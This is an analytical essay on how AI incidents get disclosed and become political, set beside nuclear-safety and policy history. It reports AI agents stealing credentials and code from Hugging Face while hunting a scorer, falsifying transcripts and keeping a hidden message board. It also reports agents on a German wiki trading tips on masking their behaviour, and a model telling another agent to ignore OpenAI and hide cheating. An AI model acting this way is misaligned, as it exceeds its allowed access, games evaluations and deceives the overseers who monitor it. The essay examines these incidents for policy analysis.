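Early in 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and stole details about the company's technology. Executives told staff in April and also informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024. It reported that executives had not disclosed it because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

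After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments, particularly China's, from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for what it called leaking. He has said the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

The other case involved Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam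 Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), says an OpenAI director learned of the missed approval from an employee, not from Altman.

Outsiders could not respond to either incident while it was secret. Publication brought critical press coverage but apparently no formal inquiry into either one, probably in large part because it came so late. By June 2024, GPT-4 had been publicly available for over a year, so an official who objected to the Indian test could no longer stop anything. The forum intrusion was also more than a year old, and OpenAI could describe it as closed.

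Secrecy was also easy in both cases because no outside organisation held evidence of its own. The hacker had stolen from OpenAI itself, and Bing's users in India could not tell which model was answering them or whether a committee had approved it. Disclosure therefore depended on insiders, who first took their concerns to the board. The board was the proper place to raise them, but it had no duty to tell anyone else.

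### What the law requires a developer to report

Under a reporting law, the company no longer chooses when to disclose an incident, at least in principle. It still makes the first decision about whether an event meets the legal definition, and it writes the first account. The report usually goes to a public body that keeps it confidential, so a company can comply in full without the public learning anything.

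California's statute, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours in an emergency. The 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead, so New York's law will exclude the same incidents that California's definition does.

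The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, so near misses do not count. The harm must be one of four types: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, a category more relevant to internal incidents. According to The Next Web, a signatory must report such a breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm within 15. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities.

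The Hugging Face breach looks like a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense. If the code covers it, and if OpenAI became aware of it on 20 July, a report was due by 25 July. If the knowledge of the team that saw the message board in May had counted as OpenAI's, the argument over when the company became aware would have begun much earlier. The Next Web observes that the wiki does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Europe therefore has much the same gap as California in covering misbehaviour that does no measurable harm.

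Experts had recommended incident reporting well before any of this happened, but to address a different problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, proposed whistleblower protections and a system for reporting adverse events. The reports were meant to track the effects of AI after deployment. Sidhu and colleagues also discuss monitoring only for systems already in use. They point out that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. An agent that escapes from a test and injures nobody is close to a textbook near miss, but the escape happens before deployment.

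### Would SB 53 cover a breach that injured nobody?

Goyal and colleagues treat the Hugging Face breach as outside SB 53. Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's definition in full. It has four clauses, and an event needs to satisfy only one. The analysis that follows is not a ruling by any authority.

**Clause 1** covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The agents took credentials and code repositories from Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt, which is enough to rule out this clause. The injury requirement would also exclude the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone was hurt as a result.

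Clause 2 covers harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. The statute limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The breach fit one of the kinds of conduct the statute lists, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it was far too small to meet either threshold.

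Clause 3 covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for several days in July, but this clause does not apply either, because no one was injured.

**Clause 4** covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, and the breach comes closest to meeting this clause. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

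The exception probably doesn't cover this incident, though a lawyer for OpenAI might argue that it does because the agents were being evaluated. The exception applies to tests designed to draw out deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure whether a model could exploit software flaws, not whether agents would falsify their own transcripts.

It is harder to say whether the agents used deception "to subvert" OpenAI's monitoring. METR found falsified transcripts, but OpenAI maintains that its monitors' logs were unaffected. The phrase "to subvert" may also cover failed attempts. The hidden message board undermined OpenAI's isolation of the agents from one another, but leaving notes where nobody is looking is not obviously deception.

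Most of the disagreement would be over the last condition. About 700 agents attacking a real company together, without any human asking them to, seems like fair evidence that the risk of something much worse had increased. OpenAI could answer that it had switched off the usual safeguards for the test, that most of the agents ran on a model it never meant to release, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a scorer worked. The statute does not define how large an increase is "material".

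So the fourth clause might cover the breach, and Goyal and colleagues' conclusion is more likely to hold for the first three. But a company has to decide on its own, within 15 days, whether its conduct meets such a vague test, and it can easily persuade itself that it does not. When California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, the claims described in a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times rested on consumer protection law and public nuisance.

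The other incidents fit the statute no better. Anthropic's models believed what Anthropic had told them about the test, so they were hardly deceiving the company. The agents on the German wiki exchanged advice on masking their behaviour, which is closer to the deception the clause describes than much of what happened at Hugging Face. But it would be difficult to connect a programmers' wiki with a catastrophe. The 2023 forum intrusion and the test in India would have met none of the statute's clauses, even if it had been in force at the time.

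### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, eleven days after admitting to the wiki episode, OpenAI published rules for disclosing such cases itself. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one, from October 2025, a model being tested on citing public sources could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that. In another, from April 2026, agents working together on local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put them on the public internet and passed round the link. CNA describes a third case, in which an unreleased model wrote unauthorised instructions to an agent during training, telling it to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating.

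OpenAI says it had observed all six in the previous six months. If that is accurate, OpenAI did not notice until March or later what its model had done in October.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case under the company's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify a third party, go on a slow track with no fixed timetable.

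The framework is better than having no rule. It gives safety staff a recognised way to press for publication, and OpenAI says it will publish before it has fully explained the behaviour. The six-day target is shorter than California's 15 days. The framework also covers events that California's definition leaves out, and it provides a procedure for cases like a wiki full of agents' messages.

However, the deadlines are firmest for the least serious incidents. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. The wiki incident might have gone there too, since the site belonged to someone else. Some delay is defensible, because a victim may need time to fix a vulnerability before it becomes public. But a deadline for telling the victim would not make the vulnerability public, and the reported timetable doesn't include one.

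OpenAI also chooses what to leave out. It said that the six reports were an initial set, that they did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers, and that nobody should use them to estimate how often models misbehave. California's lawsuit later put the number of known incidents at 80. That figure is an allegation and may count different things, but outsiders cannot tell from the published reports how many cases OpenAI considered and withheld. OpenAI has said it will work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators on more objective criteria, and that it is preparing proposals for reporting incidents to the US government. Until such criteria or a reporting system exist, OpenAI can change its framework whenever it likes.

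## When an incident becomes a scandal and a political opportunity

Australia's parliament held a hearing on the Medicare case within weeks, while the theft from OpenAI's forum and Microsoft's early GPT-4 test apparently led to no official inquiry even after the press reported them. So publicity alone does not produce a political response. Political scientists have spent forty years studying why some problems get a response and others don't, and much of that work builds on John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

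### Kingdon's policy window

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy and concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, perhaps because unemployment has risen or a bridge has collapsed. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power is interested. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and organised interests change what politicians are willing to do.

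A policy window is a period when someone can join the three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting. The people who join them are "policy entrepreneurs", advocates who put time and reputation into a proposal. According to *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024), they may be officials, lobbyists or concerned citizens.

In Kingdon's account, an advocate often has a proposal first and waits for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, advises people who hope that good evidence will persuade by itself that they must also frame the problem, have a solution ready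 and wait for the right moment.

This explains change better than it explains long periods without change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) accounts for those periods with "policy monopolies", Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's term for stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Before July 2026, frontier developers had something close to a policy monopoly over their internal incidents. They decided what counted as an incident and mostly chose which outsiders, if any, would look at it.

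### Is an internal incident a focusing event?

Kingdon used "focusing event" for a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 to events that meet the five conditions in the table. The Hugging Face breach meets them better than the German wiki episode does.

| Birkland's condition | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's agents on the German wiki |
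|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A three-day attack, after two months of build-up inside OpenAI | Months of activity; only the news was sudden |
| Relatively rare | Probably the first public case on this scale | One of several known by September |
| Harmful, or a sign of greater harm to come | Stolen credentials and code, no injuries | Unwanted pages and a moderator's lost time |
| Harm concentrated on a place or community | One company and, indirectly, its users | One site and its users |
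| Public and policymakers learn of it almost simultaneously | Yes, between 16 and 21 July | Yes, on 4 September |

The incident in the last row meets Birkland's condition even though a team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board in late May, because the condition compares the public with policymakers, and neither group knew. But simultaneous discovery is politically useful because people who would prefer a small response get no head start, as after an earthquake, and an internal incident can meet the condition without that advantage. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes the politics that follow an event as a contest over time. One side tries to attach its proposal to the event while people are alarmed, and the other tries to slow things down until the debate turns to costs. A developer that has known about an incident for weeks can start working to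 slow the response before its opponents know the incident happened.

Confidential reporting laws such as California's would keep officials and the public from learning of an incident at the same time, because the reports go only to officials. By the time voters hear of it, officials may regard it as old news.

The condition about harm causes a different difficulty, because Hugging Face's losses alone would not interest many legislators. The breach mattered mainly as a sign of what more capable agents might do, and people disagree about that more than they do about the damage from a flood. Someone has to explain to a voter who has never heard of Hugging Face why agents looking for a scorer should concern her. The Medicare entry needed less explanation because Australians rely on Medicare.

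Birkland calls events that meet his definition only *potential* focusing events, because how focal an event was becomes clear from its effects. He looked for those effects over the following two years. By that standard, nobody can judge the Hugging Face breach conclusively before July 2028.

Birkland's work suggests that whether an event has effects depends on the groups that respond to it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) compared natural disasters with industrial accidents. Most of the events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and organised groups often worked to widen the issue or contain it. His earlier book, *After Disaster* (1997), found that hurricanes influenced the agenda less than earthquakes did, although they often caused great damage. An established community of seismologists and engineers could bring proposals to Congress after each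 earthquake, while hurricanes had no comparable advocates.

Birkland now considers his early model too mechanical and writes that an event does not guarantee change, though it can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock in Congress, which had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade and passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

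### Why concealment does more damage than the fault

The sociologist John B. Thompson, in *Political Scandal* (2000), defines a scandal as conduct that breaks a norm, involves some secrecy, and provokes public condemnation once others learn of it, so an accident alone does not qualify. He calls lies, denials and obstruction meant to hide the original wrong "second-order transgressions", and these can come to matter more than the wrong itself. Watergate is the standard example. Many people who know that Richard Nixon resigned over a cover-up could not say what the burglars were looking for.

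This would apply to AI companies because people need expertise to judge whether a sandbox was adequate, but not to judge whether a company hid something. Hiding something is also a deliberate choice, while a hole in a sandbox may be no one person's fault. Once outsiders catch a company in one misleading statement, they have less reason to trust its other statements, including its promise to investigate itself. California's regulators acted against the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 partly because it had withheld information about a crash.

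The German wiki incident followed the same pattern in a milder form. Agents left notes on a programmers' site, and OpenAI could have presented this as an odd story. Because it stayed silent for weeks, the story became about its honesty instead. OpenAI defends how it classified the episode, so calling its silence a second-order transgression is a judgement rather than an established fact.

The remedy for a scandal of this kind tends to address the failure to disclose rather than the original safety failure, which is a drawback for anyone who wants oversight of safety. After the wiki story, OpenAI published its disclosure framework but did not announce the wider inquiry that some of its investigators had reportedly wanted. A developer that discloses promptly and apologises gives its critics much less to condemn, even if its sandbox was just as bad. This usefully encourages candour, but it also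 means that the size of a scandal is a poor guide to how much danger there was.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, is probably the best-documented case of a technical failure with little measurable harm and large political effects. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the Unit 2 reactor's steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of accidents and discoveries that influenced technology policy, rates the harm as too small to measure.

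In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, warned in an internal memo that operators needed clearer instructions. The company had still not sent them out when the core at Three Mile Island melted thirteen months later. OpenAI's staff similarly could see the message board on 27 June and let the test continue.

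About 140,000 people left the area after the Three Mile Island accident, which took up about 40% of the evening television news in the first week. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a power company's attempt to hide it, had opened twelve days before the accident, and journalists repeatedly compared the two. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, made the comparison easier to draw. Its vice president said the accident was not serious, and another spokesman said there was no risk of a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then announced that a meltdown was possible.

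Apparent concealment may be enough to start a scandal. The official investigation later found confusion and no systematic cover-up, but people living near the plant could not have known that at the time, and contradictory reassurances looked much like lies to them.

Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected the polls in a 1994 article. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% were on each side. Support recovered within a few months and then fell again, partly because the official report set off a second wave of coverage. An inquiry can evidently renew a political opportunity, as well as take up time while the opportunity passes.

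President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission within two weeks of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Congress gave the commission the power to issue subpoenas, and it took more than 150 depositions before reporting in October. It blamed the equipment less than the people who ran, built and regulated the plants. It criticised operator training, badly designed control rooms and a settled belief that reactors were already safe enough.

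Within seven months, the presidential commission had also traced what happened to the Babcock & Wilcox memo, because it could make the reactor supplier's engineers testify. METR and Redwood had no such power over OpenAI's staff, whose decisions were outside their remit.

The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five-member leadership with a single administrator. Carter rejected this and strengthened the chairman's powers instead. The NRC temporarily stopped issuing operating licences, then required plants to have a technical adviser on each shift, better control rooms, more thorough operator training and emergency plans for the surrounding area. It also extended a scheme, begun before the accident, that stationed its inspectors at plants. Kingdon's account fits this rather well, since the reforms that went furthest were mostly ones specialists already knew how to carry out.

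The Three Mile Island accident, in Birkland's terms, accelerated an existing trend, and its effect on nuclear power is overstated. AI Impacts notes that no new American plant began construction for decades afterwards, but also that safety rules had been tightening and utilities had been cancelling planned plants before 1979.

### Why plant owners let their peers inspect them

Utilities were planning their own inspection body before the Kemeny Commission reported, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's teams, which included staff from other utilities, spent about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and grading what they found. INPO had no legal power, and the companies had been used to running their plants as they pleased. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994),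 explains why they put up with the inspections.

They began with a shared risk, which Rees's title describes. After 1979 every owner could see that an accident at the worst-run plant might close the best-run one. Metropolitan Edison's parent company came close to bankruptcy, and its undamaged reactor on the same site stayed shut until 1985. A 1975 amendment also required every reactor owner in the country to contribute up to $5 million per reactor if an accident's liabilities exceeded the available private insurance. Careful owners therefore had good reason to want some control over careless ones.

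The careless owner had no such reason and might have preferred to leave INPO, but insurance made leaving expensive. After the accident, utilities set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to pay for replacement electricity when a plant had to shut down. The insurer covered only INPO members, and INPO's grades came to affect premiums.

A company could still pay a little more and ignore the advice, so INPO took its findings to the chief executives. At a closed annual meeting, its president showed them how each plant had scored. An executive whose plant came near the bottom had to sit among peers who knew they might lose their own reactors because of his failure. After that meeting, it was harder for plant managers to file away a critical report and ignore it.

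Criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own oversight body, sometimes failed to change how a plant was run. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then wrote to the owner's directors, blaming senior management, and the company's two top executives left. INPO's criticism had this effect only because the NRC had acted, and the NRC's power to shut plants made every other utility take INPO's advice more seriously.

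US reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the early 1990s than in 1980. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because NRC rules, better training and longer operating experience also helped. Peer inspection also had failures. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve stuck in 1977, discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor vessel's lid over several years. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant during that time.

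INPO had stronger access than METR had at OpenAI, because a plant owner could not pick its inspectors or end the arrangement after six days. But the public learned almost nothing from INPO's inspections. INPO gave its reports to the NRC on condition that they stayed confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court refused to make the NRC release them to a campaign group. Confidentiality may have made members more candid, but it also meant that outsiders had to trust an institution that belonged to the industry.

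AI developers share the exposure, but have little of the rest. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says individual developers have too little incentive to solve several problems, including the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry's reputation. He recommends an insurance mandate to encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers against catastrophic risks. He doubts that such an insurer would form without the mandate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion, but the nuclear case supports him on this point.

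The other differences are harder to fix. Utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector would often need to see the information a rival would most like to have. No American agency licenses the training of frontier models, so none can close a laboratory as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. A peer inspectorate for AI might still be worth having, but without a regulator behind it, I expect its dealings with laboratories would resemble INPO's early dealings with Peach Bottom.

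### Do warning shots work?

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI often discuss "warning shots", usually meaning events that do visible damage, or come close to it, and make a larger danger credible. Definitions vary, and AI Impacts quotes one that requires a global catastrophe. People disagree about whether smaller disasters would lead to oversight that argument alone has not produced.

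An incident may create political will because legislators find it hard to act on an abstract danger, and a concrete event gives them both a reason to act and some cover for doing so. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, for example, governments had agreed on two treaties, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond.

The Tuskegee syphilis study is closer to an internal incident. For decades, American government researchers withheld treatment from hundreds of black men with syphilis to observe the disease. Insiders had known all along, but the public learned of it only in 1972, from an Associated Press report. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which led to independent review boards for federally funded research on people. Reform can therefore follow even a long delay before disclosure. But the men were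 identifiable victims of a grave wrong, and most AI incidents so far have had no such victims.

Other accidents had less effect than their severity would suggest. An accident at an army reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961. A reactor near Detroit partially melted down in 1966, and in 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire that disabled safety systems at Browns Ferry in Alabama. None of these changed public opinion as Three Mile Island did, even though Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths.

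Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, thinks that waiting for warning shots is callous and mistaken. She argues that disasters produce confusion by default. In her example, an AI system kills intensive care patients across many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators establish the cause, the public has moved on. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already hold a view of the world that it confirms, quickly recognise that it does, and know what to do next, which takes organising and persuasion beforehand.

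The nuclear evidence mostly supports her. By 1979 the United States had an active anti-nuclear movement with allies among environmentalists and opponents of nuclear weapons, and *The China Syndrome* had just given millions of people a story that the accident fitted. None of this was in place in 1961. A 1995 comparison of West European countries by Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak found that the strength of a country's reaction to Chernobyl did not correspond to how badly it had suffered from the fallout. Germany had a strong movement with a party in parliament, while France did not.

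The origin of Covid-19 illustrates the confusion she predicts. The pandemic killed millions, and some people blamed a laboratory leak. AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on laboratory research of this kind by the end of 2023, and the dispute over the cause surely contributed. Attribution took days for the Hugging Face breach but months for the German wiki.

Elmore's account is too demanding in one respect, because people can react to a danger without understanding it accurately. In a New York Times poll after Three Mile Island, 36% of respondents thought such an accident could produce a mushroom cloud, which is impossible. Prior persuasion can direct people's alarm without making them well informed. Elmore also leads an organisation that does this persuading, so she has an interest in presenting it as important, though I think she is largely right that it is.

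If people with a proposal ready have the advantage when a policy window opens, the proposal that succeeds may have little to do with the crisis. Petridou and colleagues give the Iraq War as an example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate to argue for a firm link between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, and the United States invaded Iraq.

The mismatch between a scandal and the law that follows can be less obvious, and the outcome better. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An official at the Food and Drug Administration had kept the drug off the American market using powers she already had. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a drug bill concerned largely with prices, and the scandal got it passed. The best-known provision of the resulting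 law requires manufacturers to prove that new drugs are effective, although thalidomide was effective as a sedative and the scandal was about its safety.

AI Impacts also lists mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep among the events that contributed to Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, though it rates both as having little relevance to such crops. This evidence is weaker because it rests largely on the fact that opposition to the crops rose in the same years, and AI Impacts says it is less sure of examples it has not studied in depth.

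METR had its questions for such an investigation ready before OpenAI agreed to one, a modest example of people attaching a ready proposal to a problem. But other people could have used the same breach to demand export controls, limits on openly available models or more public money for cyber defence. An incident that discredits a developer does not in itself favour outside oversight over these other measures.

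Some people who want strict limits on AI argue that the public and politicians can become concerned without a catastrophe. They say that the public is inattentive rather than indifferent, that job losses or open letters can also attract attention, and that politicians would treat the danger from AI as they treat the threat of war if they understood that their own lives were at risk.

Legislation sometimes comes before an incident. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. California enacted SB 53 ten months before the breach of Hugging Face. But both cases show that an early law may fall short. The Vienna Convention set no binding limits on the chemicals responsible. The Montreal Protocol added them in 1987, after the discovery had made the danger vivid and while manufacturers were developing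 substitutes. SB 53 may not cover the first large incident since its enactment.

Broad agreement may not be enough either. Companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests for dangerous viruses, and much of the industry supports a law requiring it. Yet a bill to require screening sat in a congressional committee for more than seven months without being taken up for amendment. No attacker has yet exploited the lack of a requirement, so other business seems more pressing.

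All of these arguments draw on a biased sample. Historians and campaigners remember Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and thalidomide partly because so much followed from them, so a list of famous accidents makes accidents look more influential than they are. AI Impacts set out to collect events that had influenced policy, so nearly all its entries are paired with policies. A fair test would start with every accident of a given kind and measure how often anything changed. Birkland's comparison of disasters comes closer to this, as does the series of American reactor accidents before 1979, most of which had little political effect. For AI, even a complete list of public incidents would overstate the odds of a response, because it would omit incidents that companies hid.

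## How an incident changes the balance of power inside a company

A safety researcher who wants a test stopped normally has to argue from a danger that nobody has seen, against a colleague who has a launch date to meet. An incident improves her position. If she warned about the problem earlier, it proves her right, and if she put the warning in writing, it is also evidence against the managers who set it aside. Being proved right is partly luck, since a large company receives many warnings and people remember the ones that came true, but it still affects whom executives listen to.

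Delay also becomes easier to defend. An executive who holds back a product over a hypothetical fault has to explain the lost revenue to investors, but after a break-in, investors already know the reason from the news. The researcher also gains allies outside the company. Victims want to know what happened, legislators want witnesses, and evaluators want the same logs she has been asking for. Anyone who overrules her may have to defend that decision in public.

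Security and legal staff may gain influence too. Security staff run the response to an incident, and lawyers check every statement about it because any of those statements could turn up in court. Both groups have professional reasons to want fewer outsiders looking at the company's systems. An incident could therefore give safety researchers more say over how the company trains its models while leaving them less free to discuss it with anyone. This is only a hypothesis. For it to hold, rules on outside contact would have to tighten after an incident, security or legal staff would have to be pressing for the change, and the cause would have to be the incident rather than some other worry, such as a rival learning trade secrets.

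The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he argued that complaints carry more weight when the people complaining could plausibly leave. But those who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation then loses its most persistent critics. OpenAI's staff threatened exit in 2023 and relied mostly on voice in 2026.

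### Four days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its directors had to serve the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Most of them were independent and held no equity (OpenAI, 2023). Four of the six directors removed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as the company's president.

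The only reason the directors gave was that Altman had hindered the board's work by not being "consistently candid" with it, and they gave no examples.

Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described Marc Benioff of Salesforce trying to recruit the same people.

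Also on Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless every director stepped down and Altman returned. They wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. City AM reported about 500 signatures, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day.

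Sutskever reportedly signed too, three days after helping to remove Altman. Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus* reports that the staff wanted former congressman Will Hurd and former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor as new independent directors. Investors were still pushing for Altman's return, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The remaining directors gave way on Tuesday. Altman was reinstated four days after his removal, according to Good Morning America.

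The directors did get some concessions in return. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Taylor became chair, and Altman did not rejoin the board until a law firm had reviewed the affair.

### Was the removal about safety?

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board's decision arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

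OpenAI did not publish the full report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". Taylor was one of the two people the staff's letter had proposed as directors, and he now chaired the board that had commissioned the review. These ties don't make the review's findings wrong, but they are a good reason to want to read the full report.

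Toner and McCauley defended their decision in May 2024, saying they had a duty to keep oversight independent and to protect the mission. Toner said on a podcast that the board had not known about the launch of ChatGPT until it was public, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. The new directors replied that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact (D'Cruze, 2024, *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members*).

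Even if WilmerHale is right that no safety concern prompted the removal, Toner could also be right that the board's ability to oversee safety was at stake. Part-time directors learn about a company's safety work mostly from its executives, so directors who stop trusting the chief executive can no longer oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. Without the full report or the evidence the directors relied on, outsiders cannot tell how much of their distrust concerned safety.

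At least one director knew about a minor internal incident, Microsoft's reported test of an early GPT-4 in India. The incident could not bring the directors outside support because the public did not know about it.

### Why the directors lost

OpenAI's directors had all the legal authority they needed, and no shareholder could vote them out. However, they could only decide who held which office. They appointed a new chief executive but could not make anyone work for him, and most of the company's value was in the knowledge of its 770 employees.

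A threat by hundreds of people to resign together is usually not very believable, because each of them has to give up a salary and trust the others to follow. Microsoft's job offer removed most of the financial loss, and as more staff signed, each had much less reason to fear resigning alone. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so the staff could have resumed similar work there fairly quickly.

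Employees also had financial reasons to sign. OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and many employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart. The 747 signatures are therefore weak evidence that the directors had misjudged Altman, though they strongly suggest that the staff had bargaining power.

The directors could have held firm and let the employees leave, but they would have kept authority over a company with almost no staff. The same people would then have built the same technology at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to put humanity ahead of shareholders.

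The directors also had few allies, partly through their own choices. WilmerHale found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. The directors never published an example of dishonesty that employees or the press could judge. No victim was demanding answers and no regulator was investigating. Publishing their evidence might not have changed the outcome, given how much money the staff had at risk, but it would have given undecided employees a reason not to sign.

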